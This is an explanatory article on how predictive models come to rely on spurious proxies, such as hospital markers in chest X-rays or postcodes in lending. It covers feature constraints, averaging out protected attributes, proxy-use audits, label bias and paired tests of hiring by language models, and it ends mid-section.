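# Keeping models from relying on spurious proxies in high-stakes decisions: feature constraints and explanation audits

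## What a spurious proxy is and how a model comes to rely on one

A spurious proxy is information that a predictive model uses in place of the evidence its decision should rest on, and that happens to correlate with the right answer in the model's training data. A lending model may rely on an applicant's postcode instead of their repayment record, and a diagnostic model may rely on a mark that a technician left on an X-ray. The model can then make wrong predictions about people for whom the correlation does not hold. The proxy can also reintroduce a factor that law or policy has ruled out, such as race.

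A *feature* is any piece of information a model uses, either an input column such as income or an internal pattern the model has formed from pixels or words. A *proxy* is a feature that carries information about something else, as a postcode in a segregated city carries information about race. Relying on a proxy can be appropriate, as when doctors use a shadow on a lung image to detect an infection. The outcome a model predicts can also be a proxy, as when a health system uses costs as a stand-in for medical need. A *spurious correlation* is an association in the training data that does not reflect what the decision should depend on and may not hold elsewhere, and a *shortcut* is a decision rule that exploits one. A *protected attribute* is a characteristic such as race, sex, age or disability that law or policy forbids as a basis for a decision.

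### Why training produces shortcuts

Developers usually train a model on past cases paired with the correct answers, called labels. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. The measure of error doesn't include why a prediction is right, so if most photographs of cows show grass, a rule that detects grass lowers the error much as a rule that detects cows does.

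Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) give a toy example in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small neural network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but it dropped to random guessing when the shapes moved to other corners, because it had learned to classify them by location. At least three rules fit the training pictures (shape, location, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and nothing in the data favored one over the others.

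Developers normally test a model's accuracy on a random part of their data that they set aside, but this part contains the same correlations as the rest. A model that relies on a shortcut can therefore score as well as one that uses the intended rule. Only data that differ systematically from the training data can distinguish the two. Collecting more data of the same kind does not help much, because large datasets have systematic biases too.

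*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) shows that a model can over-rely on a shortcut even when another feature predicts the label more reliably. The paper distinguishes a feature's *predictivity*, how reliably it indicates the label, from its *availability*, how easily a model can extract it from the input. In one artificial dataset, a "core" feature indicated the label correctly 90% of the time, while a shortcut feature did so 85% of the time but had a signal 64 times as strong. Neural networks relied on the shortcut more than a statistically optimal classifier would. Linear models showed little of this bias, and deeper networks showed more. A factor of 64 is extreme, but in a version with pictures of circles and squares, a standard image network favored the less predictive object when its availability, set by its size in the picture, was only four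 times as great. Image backgrounds usually cover more pixels than the object of interest, which may be why they so often become shortcuts.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

In the best-known medical case, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a standard image network, DenseNet-121, to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their paper, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a patient network in Indiana. They trained the network on images from NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both, and kept the Indiana images for outside testing.

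The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The model trained on both hospitals reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those hospitals, but only 0.815 in Indiana. More surprisingly, the same model did worse on each hospital's images alone than on the two sets combined, with an AUC of 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH.

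The explanation is that 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. More than 90% of the pneumonia images in the pooled data therefore came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from NIH. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient, without using any information about the lungs, gets an AUC of 0.861.

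To check that the model was using this difference, Zech and colleagues built five artificial cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every cohort had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and only the split of cases between the hospitals changed.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on new images from the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
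| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted the disease, the better the model performed on patients from its training hospitals and the worse it performed on patients in Indiana. When the training hospitals had equal rates of the disease, the gap between the two results disappeared.

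Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from, and it was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Heatmaps showed that the metal token technicians place in the corner of the X-ray field to mark left and right contributed strongly to its predictions. These heatmaps came from the hospital-identification network, although retellings often say that the pneumonia model relied on the token. Cropping out the corner would not have removed the information about the hospital, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

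Restricting a model to one hospital might not have fixed the problem either. Within Mount Sinai, a network could perfectly separate portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The researchers discovered only afterwards, by looking through the images, that the two departments used scanners from different manufacturers.

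The study has limitations. Indiana supplied only 39 pneumonia cases, so the figures for Indiana are imprecise (the 0.815 has a 95% interval from 0.745 to 0.885). The hospitals' labels also came from different procedures, and Mount Sinai's was more liberal. The cohort experiment is the strongest part of the study because it changed only one thing. A more recent study of lung cancer models, *Deceptive bias measurement in deep learning*, used a similar idea. When the training data from a medical center included only one of two cancer types, three networks made fewer errors on that type at that center and more on the missing one. The networks had learned to associate the center's artifacts with the only label in its training data.

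### Encoding, reliance and legitimacy

The hospital-naming network showed that the images contained information about the hospital, and the cohort experiment showed that pneumonia predictions depended on that information. *Encoding* means that information about an attribute can be read from a model's inputs or activations (the numbers its internal layers compute), whether or not the decision uses it. *Reliance* means that changing or removing that information would change the decision. In *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) warned that a model may encode a protected characteristic and that it remains unclear how to establish whether the model uses it.

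A patient characteristic can be easy to read from a model's activations yet contribute little to its predictions. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tested six image models on 230,697 X-rays from one hospital, none of which had been used in the models' earlier training. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, to read patient characteristics from the activations. They then subtracted the part of the activations that a linear method could predict from a characteristic, retrained the disease classifiers on the remainder and recorded the loss in AUC. Probes read sex with an AUC of 0.942, yet removing it lowered the disease classifiers' AUC by less than 0.001. For race, a Black-versus-White comparison, the figures were 0.83 and 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to read, with a probe AUC of 0.774, but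 removing it caused the largest loss, 0.018. The strength of the association between a characteristic and a finding in the hospital's data explained about half of the variation in these losses.

A probe's ability to detect race is therefore poor evidence that race affects the diagnosis. But a small loss in AUC doesn't rule out an effect. Kim and colleagues measured only linear use, and after the removal a small neural network could still detect sex at 0.97 and race at 0.91. Average accuracy can also stay the same while individual decisions change in both directions.

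Even when a model clearly relies on a feature, that reliance may or may not be legitimate. Glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve, becomes far more common with age, and both aging and the disease alter the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, removed age and sex from the internal features of models that detect glaucoma in retinal photographs, and on one small dataset the AUC fell by as much as 0.09. The models may have treated older-looking eyes as diseased, a shortcut that would lead them to wrongly flag healthy old people. Or the signs of glaucoma may partly resemble the signs of age, so that removing age also removed some of the signs of disease. Either explanation would produce the same drop, though Sharma's further test on patients matched for age favored the shortcut.

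Using a sensitive attribute seems defensible in many medical cases. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, point out that breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma in people with lighter skin, so ignoring sex or skin tone may worsen diagnosis. But relying on these attributes can harm atypical patients, such as a man with breast cancer. They count an attribute's effect as a shortcut when it harms fairness without considerably improving performance, and they leave the user to decide what "considerably" means. That seems right, because no measurement of a model can determine the threshold. In lending and hiring, the law settles part of the question by forbidding decisions based on certain attributes.

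Even a correlation that holds everywhere can be poor evidence. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, so a model can score well by finding drains. Zech and colleagues warned that such a model might miss the untreated patients in an emergency department, who need the diagnosis most. A model makes a similar mistake if it rates pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because they receive more intensive care. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) looked for the drain shortcut in MedCLIP, a newer model pretrained on X-rays and medical text. Its AUC was 0.840 on images with drains and 0.812 on those without, a much smaller gap than the 0.940 and 0.770 they cite for an older network. They also saw signs of a shortcut in the model's later layers. Their evidence is suggestive at best, since three of the five images they inspected by eye had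 wrong drain labels.

### Explanations, plausible and faithful

An explanation of what a decision rested on can take several forms. A *feature attribution* scores how much each input contributed to one prediction. For a refused loan, it might give low income a score of 0.6 and the postcode 0.1. A *rationale* is the evidence or reasoning that a person or model offers for a decision, such as a radiologist's circle around a shadow or a language model's sentence about two missed payments. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats highlighted input words, free-text explanations and step-by-step reasoning as forms of explanation with different weaknesses.

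*Plausibility* is how well an explanation matches what people think the reasons should be. For example, a heatmap that highlights the lungs is plausible to a radiologist. *Fidelity*, often called faithfulness in the literature, is how well an explanation matches what the prediction actually depended on. The same heatmap has low fidelity if covering the lungs doesn't change the prediction but covering the metal token reverses it.

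Researchers often score an explanation's plausibility by comparing the model's highlights with those that people marked, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) notes. This comparison does not measure whether the explanation is faithful to the model's reasoning. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) gives the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that does not reflect the model's reasoning. That may be the worst combination, because the explanation gives the judge false grounds for trust. An unconvincing but faithful explanation is far more useful for finding a spurious proxy.

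### Constraining a model and auditing it

The two broad responses to a spurious proxy are *constraining* the model, which limits what it can use, and *auditing* it, which checks what it does use. Most constraints require control over training. Deleting an input column, for example, means fitting the model again without it. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, penalize a model during training for sensitivity to regions that annotators have marked as irrelevant. Other methods edit a finished model's activations, which requires access to its internals but not always a full retraining.

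An audit can be done with less access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the levels of access in the table below. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes who typically has each level.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Who typically has it | Use in looking for a proxy |
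|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Submit cases, see outputs | Outside researchers, civil society, users | Change an attribute and compare decisions |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as certain activations | Trusted third parties, some regulators | Probe for encoding where activations are available |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients, the ability to retrain | Internal teams, some regulators | Remove information inside the model and measure the effect |
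| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, internal test results | Internal teams; regulators for some documents and logs | Find the correlation at its source |

Researchers differ on how useful black-box access is. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that it is the minimum an audit needs, because the outputs are evidence of how this particular system behaves. Casper and colleagues argue, in effect, that this minimum is not enough, because a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning stays biased, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs on the test cases. These positions are compatible. Reliance is a fact about behavior, so an outsider who submits well-chosen cases can demonstrate it, at least for those cases. Finding its source is harder. Sharma could see from scores alone that glaucoma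 predictions rose with age among healthy eyes, but could not tell whether the cause was age itself or something correlated with it. In the pneumonia study, the imbalance between hospitals was plain in the training data but would have been very hard to infer from queries.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that developers still decide what access third parties get to the most advanced AI systems, and that this access is often limited to black-box queries.

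## Removing inputs and choosing the target

The simplest constraint is to delete the column for a protected attribute such as race, an approach often called fairness through unawareness. This guarantees that two applicants who differ only in race get the same score, but race can still influence the scores because the fitting procedure will use any remaining feature that correlates with race.

### How a deleted attribute keeps its influence

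Suppose that a lender's staff have scored applicants by income for years, but have taken two points off for members of a group G:

past score = income − 2 × (1 for members of G, 0 for everyone else)

Half of the applicants belong to G, and incomes are distributed the same way in both groups. The records also contain a postcode flag that marks one part of the city, where 80% of G and 20% of the others live. Within each group, income is independent of address. The staff never looked at the flag, so a linear model fitted to all three columns gives the flag a coefficient of zero.

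Now the lender deletes the column for G and refits the model by least squares, which picks the coefficients with the smallest average squared error. Of the flagged applicants, 80% belong to G, so on average their past scores are 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points below their incomes. For unflagged applicants, the gap is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. The refitted model therefore predicts income minus 1.6 for flagged applicants and income minus 0.4 for unflagged ones. The flag's coefficient has gone from 0 to −1.2, though postcodes have no more to do with the scores than before.

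Members of G now lose 0.8 × 1.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.36 points on average, and the others lose 0.64. The gap between the groups is 0.72 points, or 36% of the original two points.

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. When a linear model loses a variable, the coefficient of a remaining variable becomes its own effect plus the lost variable's effect times the slope that predicts the lost variable from the remaining one. Here the slope is 0.6, since 80% of flagged and 20% of unflagged applicants belong to G, so the flag's coefficient becomes 0 + (−2 × 0.6) = −1.2. The groups' flag rates also differ by 0.6, so the gap between the groups is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 times the effect of belonging to G.

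One flag is a mild case, as real lenders have hundreds of columns. Suppose there are n flags like this one, independent of each other within each group. By symmetry they all get the same coefficient, −2b, where b is the slope on each flag when all of them together predict membership of G. Three quantities determine b:

- Each flag has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
- Each flag has a covariance with membership of 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, since 40% of all applicants are both flagged and in G.
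- Any two flags have a covariance of 0.6² × 0.25 = 0.09, which arises only because both depend on the group.

Least squares requires b × (0.25 + 0.09(n − 1)) = 0.15, so b = 0.15 / (0.16 + 0.09n). The share of the gap that survives is n × b × 0.6, which gives

surviving share = 0.09n / (0.16 + 0.09n)

The surviving share is 53% for two flags, 74% for five and 85% for ten. Deleting the proxies as well is therefore less effective than it sounds. A lender with ten such flags who finds and deletes five reduces the surviving share only from 85% to 74%. Real features overlap more than these do, so each extra one adds less, but the share still rises with the number of features.

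*Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) describes a similar case in lending. Some loan clerks charge non-White applicants higher interest rates. A model trained on their decisions without race as an input weights postcode in proportion to its correlation with race. The result is the same as redlining, the historical practice of refusing loans to whole neighborhoods, though nobody intended it.

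Ordinary credit records vary in how strongly they encode a protected attribute, so leakage has to be measured case by case. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) trained models to predict the gender of 30,000 Taiwanese credit card customers from the other columns, and reached an AUC of at most 0.65. The postcode flag in the example would have an AUC of 0.80 for membership of G. A single flag with an AUC of only 0.65 would preserve 9% of the gap. Navya and colleagues conclude that credit models discriminate through these columns, but their test shows only that the columns encode gender, not that credit models rely on that information. The default-prediction models they audited treated men and women nearly alike on the standard fairness measures. Leakage can also come from inputs a developer wouldn't think to check, such as college names that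 reveal race on anonymized resumes.

### Fitting with the attribute and averaging it out

The developer can fix this by keeping the protected attribute in the data while fitting the model and taking it out afterwards. With G in the data, the model can assign the two-point penalty to G itself instead of to the postcode. The developer then scores every applicant twice, once as a member of G and once as a non-member, and averages the two scores, weighting each by that group's share of the population. The decision therefore doesn't require knowing the applicant's actual group.

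In the lending example, the full model is income − 2 × G, and the flag has zero weight. Half of the population belongs to G, so the averaged score is income − 1 for everyone. The table shows how many points each kind of applicant gains or loses relative to their income.

| Applicant | Share of applicants | Past scores | Refitted without G | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In G, flagged | 40% | −2 | −1.6 | −1 |
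| In G, not flagged | 10% | −2 | −0.4 | −1 |
| Not in G, flagged | 10% | 0 | −1.6 | −1 |
| Not in G, not flagged | 40% | 0 | −0.4 | −1 |

The applicants in the third row had never faced the penalty, but deleting G imposed most of it on them because of where they live.

In this example, the lender could also get the same result by deleting the flag, since the flag is useless. Averaging is better when a proxy also carries information that the lender may legitimately use. If living in the flagged area lowered the score by 0.5 for everyone, a model without G would give the flag a coefficient of −1.7, which combines that −0.5 with the −1.2 the flag picks up as a proxy for G. Deleting the flag would remove both effects, while the averaged model would keep only the −0.5.

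Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, proposed this approach for models that assign prices or eligibility. They demonstrated it on data from a US system that profiles unemployed workers to decide who gets help finding a job. They argued that it removes proxy effects and predicts better than banning all the contentious variables. Grabowicz and colleagues extended the idea to models in general and proved that averaging preserves the combined influence of the remaining features under two measures of influence.

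They also compared it with other fairness methods on three standard datasets, covering criminal reoffending, German credit applicants and US incomes. For the reoffending data, they deleted 500 records of Black defendants who had not reoffended, to make the racial bias worse. Averaging removed the direct influence of race or sex and kept the weights of the two most correlated features close to those in the full model. Most of the other methods produced more equal outcomes between groups, but they did this by using the protected attribute directly or by changing the weights of correlated features, and they were often less accurate. A fairness constraint can apparently create a spurious proxy as well as remove one. In one synthetic test, methods that forced equal outcomes came to rely on a feature that had no effect on the label, because it correlated with the group and so helped to satisfy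 the constraint.

Averaging removes only the direct effect of the attribute. If discrimination by employers has lowered the incomes of G, the averaged score will still reflect it. Grabowicz and colleagues recommend first modeling income with the attribute, averaging it out there, and then using the corrected income in the lending model. Someone has to decide which features need this correction, because the data alone can't determine it. The method also involves scoring people who may not exist. In the US income data, the feature most correlated with sex is being a husband, so scoring each person as both a man and a woman means scoring female husbands, for whom the model has almost no data. The tests used simple logistic models, so there is less evidence that the method works for complex ones.

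*Learning from Discriminatory Training Data* (2019) replaces the population shares in the average with weights chosen to optimize the result. In the lending example, changing the weights would shift everyone's score by the same amount, which can change who is approved under a fixed cutoff but not how applicants rank. If the effect of income differs between groups, the weights can also change the ranking.

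The legal objection is that the developer has still used a protected attribute to build the model, even though no applicant's own race or sex enters their score. Under US law, basing a decision on a protected attribute is disparate treatment, and a plaintiff might argue that using coefficients fitted with race qualifies. Lenders often can't use the method anyway, because US rules generally bar them from collecting race and sex for loans other than mortgages. In Europe, IZA World of Labor (2021) reports, rules adopted to comply with privacy law make it unlawful to include gender, age or ethnicity in the models that profile jobseekers. Grabowicz (2022) disagrees about the legal risk in *Fair and explainable machine learning under current legal frameworks*, writing that averaging is "arguably" legal but that dropping the attribute from tainted data arguably is not, because it induces indirect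 discrimination. In the *Iowa Law Review*, the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz list among possible reforms a requirement that firms use models that isolate the predictive power of non-suspect variables, which would make something like averaging compulsory.

### Finding a proxy inside a model

A developer who has inherited a model or can't refit it needs a way to tell whether it uses a proxy. Correlations between the model's inputs and the protected attribute show only that the inputs encode the attribute. In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) say *proxy use* occurs when a single component of the model both produces output associated with the protected attribute and influences the model's final output. A component can be one input or any intermediate calculation, such as a branch of a decision tree.

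Their examples concern a bank and four postcodes, two mostly White and two mostly Black. In the first, the bank approves applicants from the two White postcodes, so it uses "is this a White postcode?" as a proxy for race. In the second, it approves applicants from one White and one Black postcode. It still uses the postcode column, but the test it applies has no association with race. In the third, the bank uses postcodes to sort applicants by race, then approves enough people with little interest in a loan that race and approval no longer correlate. An auditor who looked only at approval rates could not tell the second and third cases apart, but one who can inspect the model would find the racial sorting step in the third.

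Datta and colleagues measure association with normalized mutual information:

association = 1 − (H(X given Z) + H(Z given X)) / H(X, Z)

X is the component's output, Z is the protected attribute, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The result is 0 when X and Z are independent and 1 when each perfectly determines the other. Prediction has to work in both directions because, with enough columns, the full set of inputs will predict almost any attribute, so a one-way definition would count nearly every model as using a proxy. Influence is measured by replacing a component's output for one person with its output for another person drawn at random, leaving everything else unchanged, and recording how often the decision changes. In the lending example, the postcode flag's association with G is 0.16 regardless of the model. The flag moves the score by 1.2 points in the model refitted without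 G and has no influence in the averaged model, so only the refitted model can count as using it as a proxy.

The search checks every component and lists those that exceed chosen thresholds on both measures. A person must then judge each one. Datta and colleagues trained a model on 125 Japanese credit applications with gender removed. The component most associated with gender was whether the applicant had a job. They note that a lender could defend using this component as a business necessity, since joblessness is relevant to repayment.

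If the use isn't defensible, there are several things to do about it:

- Rewrite the feature so that it no longer contains the attribute. In a model trained on about 48,000 US census records, again without gender, the first split was on "relationship", whose values include husband and wife. Datta and colleagues say that the ideal fix is to take the gender out of that column.
- Replace part of the model with a constant. Their repair algorithm tries each calculation in and around the offending component, keeps the replacements that bring it below a threshold, and picks the one that costs the least accuracy. It repeats this until no unacceptable use remains. On the census model, it left the relationship split in place but replaced a later split on education, which sharply reduced the influence of the first.
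- Refit the model with the attribute and average it out, where the law allows this.

Repair by constants has an advantage over deleting the column and refitting because the model is not refitted, so it cannot learn to use another feature in the proxy's place. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (2017), a companion paper by the same group, reports that the repaired models kept acceptable accuracy. However, the guarantee covers only the definition and thresholds the developer chose.

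A proxy is harder to find when it is spread over many weak features. With ten postcode flags, each flag has a coefficient of only −0.28, but together they account for 85% of the gap. A search for single influential components could miss them all. In a sum such as this one, the algorithm can treat any group of terms as one component, but ten flags already form more than a thousand groups. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) solves this problem for linear regression by turning the search into an optimization problem that a computer can solve efficiently, with an allowance for inputs that business necessity justifies. In decision forests and other complicated models, the search can still miss a large set of different components that each have little influence. The method also requires full access to the model and a dataset that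 records the protected attribute, and a developer who wants to hide a proxy can write the model so that the search fails. It is therefore more useful to developers who want to find their own mistakes than to outsiders who suspect a lender.

### What happens when lenders exclude gender

In the lending example, the past scores were unfair and the two groups were equally deserving. But lenders usually train models on whether past borrowers repaid. A protected attribute may then carry real information about risk, and removing it can hurt the group that the law is meant to protect.

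Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, used public data from a fintech lender with more than 300,000 borrowers to simulate three legal regimes, which Ovchinnikov (2022) describes in *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending*. Singapore lets lenders collect gender and use it in the model. The European Union roughly lets them collect it but not use it as a feature in individual decisions. Outside mortgage lending, the United States forbids both. Banning the use of gender substantially increased discrimination against women and slightly reduced profits. In one simulation, letting the model use gender reduced women's rejection rates by 30 to 50 percent and left men's unchanged, according to *AI Bias*, a summary from the Smith School of Business.

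Their explanation is that women in the data were better risks than men with the same record, while men tended to have stronger records on things such as work experience. A model that minimizes total error fits the majority, who are men, and it can't correct for the difference without gender as an input. In older statistical models, the harm came from omitted-variable bias, as in the derivation above. In the machine learning models, Kelley and colleagues traced it to the construction and selection of features before and around the fitting, whether by the developer or an automated procedure. Without gender, these steps picked different features and dropped variables that are informative only in combination with gender.

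They also tried remedies for lenders who can't use gender as an input. Rebalancing the numbers of men and women in the training data reduced discrimination, as did taking gender into account when choosing the model's settings, with varying losses of accuracy and profit. Guessing each applicant's gender from other data and using the guess reduced discrimination further, with almost no loss of accuracy and slightly higher profits. The most effective remedy was therefore to add a proxy on purpose, which shows that "no proxies" is a poor general rule.

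Other lending data also suggest that leaving gender out of a model can hurt women. Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019) found this in *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences*, which used a sample of 79,386 car loan customers from a major European bank, according to a summary by the University of Edinburgh Business School (2019). In the Dominican Republic, 93% of women had higher credit scores under separate models for men and women than under a shared one, according to the development research group IPA (2019). Higher scores aren't necessarily more accurate, but Paul Gertler's *Gender-Differentiated Digital Credit Algorithms Using Machine Learning* reports that splitting a model by gender made credit allocation fairer with little effect on the model's predictions.

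*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) is the most informative recent test, and it uses new data rather than Kelley's. The data cover 79,251 three-year personal loans that a US fintech platform made in 2019 and include every variable in the platform's risk model. The paper compares the profit on loans to different groups. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to each group should be about equally profitable, and a group whose loans earn more is probably paying too much for its risk. Loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers.

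The platform wouldn't release its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained their own model on the same variables, without race or gender. It overestimated women's risk of default and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. A second model that included race and gender was well calibrated, with predicted default rates matching observed rates in every group. The overall AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667. But under the second model, approval rates would rise by 1.5 percentage points for women and fall by 3 points for Black applicants, and the average interest rate for Black borrowers would rise by 0.8 points.

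This confirms the finding for women in a different lender's data. It also shows that excluding an attribute doesn't always harm protected groups, since Black borrowers on this platform paid less than their measured risk would imply. Coots and colleagues point out a tension in the law. Using race and gender in the model would be disparate treatment, but the price gaps that come from leaving them out might be *disparate impact*, a neutral practice that harms a protected group more than others without adequate justification. The study's weaknesses are that the platform inferred race and gender from names and addresses, the reconstructed model is only a stand-in for the real one, and the profit test can detect unfair prices but not unfair refusals.

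Averaging out gender wouldn't have solved this platform's problem. In the lending example, spreading the two-point penalty evenly was right because the penalty reflected prejudice. If it had reflected a true difference in repayment, the averaged model would have overrated everyone in G by one point and underrated everyone else by one. Whether to average an attribute out or keep it as a predictor depends on why its coefficient isn't zero, which depends on how the labels came about.

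### When the label is the proxy

Sometimes the most damaging proxy in a model is the outcome it predicts. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined a commercial algorithm of a kind that US health systems use to select patients with complex needs for extra care. It scored patients' risk by predicting how much each would cost, on the theory that sicker patients cost more. But Black patients have less access to care, so less money is spent on them than on equally sick White patients. At any risk score, the Black patients were considerably sicker than the White ones.

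Black patients made up 17.7% of those who got the extra help. Without the disparity, the figure would have been 46.5%. This second figure assumes that Black and White patients with the same score are equally sick, but it is often misquoted as the result of a new algorithm. Chicago Booth recounts that the manufacturer later confirmed the bias in its own data on more than 3.5 million patients, then worked with the researchers on a different label, which combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions. This reduced the bias by about 85% on one measure.

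No choice of inputs could have achieved what changing the label did. A model that predicted cost perfectly would still have ranked a Black patient below an equally sick White patient whose care cost more, and it would have scored perfectly on the usual accuracy tests. Where a better label exists, changing the label probably gives the most benefit for the effort of the remedies in this section, because it also changes which features are useful for prediction. But someone has to notice the problem first, which in this case required data on patients' health as well as their bills.

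### When an extra feature makes decisions worse

Often a better label doesn't exist. Courts want to know who will commit another crime, but the records only show who was arrested. When a model has to be trained on such a label, the usual advice to include every available input can be wrong. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) worked out when that advice fails in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*.

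They compare a model with an extra feature to one without it. Both learn to predict the recorded label (arrest), but what matters is their error on the true outcome (crime). For ideal models, the difference in average squared error is

error with the feature − error without it = V − 2C

V is the extra variation in the recorded label that the feature explains, and it is never negative. C is the covariance between the fuller model's predictions and the true outcome among people with the same values for the other features. Adding the feature improves predictions of the true outcome only if C is more than half of V. If C is zero or negative, the feature makes those predictions worse, however much it improves predictions of the label.

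A single feature that enters the model linearly should be left out if, among people who are otherwise alike, it correlates with the label but is either uncorrelated with the true outcome or correlated with it in the opposite direction.

The postcode flag is an example of the last case. Suppose applicants deserve a score equal to their income. With G deleted, a model that uses the flag has an average squared error of 0.64 against the past scores, and a model that uses income alone has an error of 1, so the model with the flag does better on any ordinary test. Against the deserved scores, the errors are 1.36 with the flag and 1 without it. Since V is 0.36 and C is zero, the formula gives this same difference of 0.36.

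A person's neighborhood can even predict arrest and offending in opposite directions. If two people have the same number of past arrests but one lives in a heavily policed area, that person has probably committed fewer offenses, because police there catch a larger share of them. If where people live has little effect on how much crime they commit, that person is also less likely to offend again, but may well be more likely to be arrested again. In that case, a model that uses neighborhood to predict arrest will wrongly rank that person as more likely to reoffend.

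Whether this happens in practice depends on how future crime relates to neighborhood, given age and past arrests. Nobody can observe that relationship, and a developer can't infer it from the arrest data. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues took 25,918 felony arrest cases from a large US county and simulated future crime under different assumptions about the relationship. Leaving neighborhood out gave better predictions of crime when the relationship was negative, and including it was better when the relationship was sufficiently positive.

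The health data measure illness as well as cost, so they can be used to test whether a model that predicts cost finds more sick patients when it has fewer inputs. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two such models on a synthetic version of the data that Obermeyer and colleagues had released. One used 150 predictors, and the other used 128, without past spending and demographics. They then counted how many of the patients each model selected went on to have at least three chronic diseases. At every program size, the smaller model found more of these patients, and it also enrolled more Black patients. The comparison removed past spending and demographics together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. But it does show that removing inputs can make a model more equal and better at finding sick patients, even when it is still trained to predict cost instead of illness.

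This doesn't justify deleting features in general. If the label differs from the truth only by random noise, more information helps, and the lending studies found that removing gender made matters worse. The case for leaving out a feature is much stronger when it has no obvious bearing on the risk in question, such as an address in a crime prediction, because such features tend to add little about the true outcome and can pick up a lot of the label's bias. Where the true outcome is expensive to measure, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting it for a small sample. Even if the sample is too small to train a model on, it can be enough to check whether a doubtful feature helps.

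## Changing one attribute and comparing decisions

An outside auditor with only black-box access can test whether a model uses race by submitting the same case twice, changing only race or something that signals it, and comparing the decisions. This *paired test* directly measures the model's reliance on the changed attribute.

Researchers first used the method on human employers. In the best-known study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés that carried distinctively White or Black names. Résumés with White names drew 50% more callbacks, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). An employer would notice two copies of the same résumé, but a language model can judge each copy in a separate session, so the auditor gets a decision on both.

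Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, started from 801 real applications for teaching jobs in a Texas school district:

1. They removed the signs of each applicant's identity. Besides the name, these included pronouns, titles, mentions of a husband or wife, and the college, since a historically Black or women's college would give the applicant away.
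2. They made eight versions of each application, one for every combination of four races and two genders. Each version got a name drawn from 20 for its group and a college drawn at random from three similar Texas universities.
3. They asked the models to report the race and gender of each version. In most cases the answers matched the intended group more than 90% of the time.
4. They asked for a hiring rating from 1 to 5 and compared the versions.

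The third step is easy to skip, but without it a finding of no difference could just mean that the model missed the cue. The eight models tested rated women moderately higher than men and generally rated Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants higher than White ones.

### Effect size and significance

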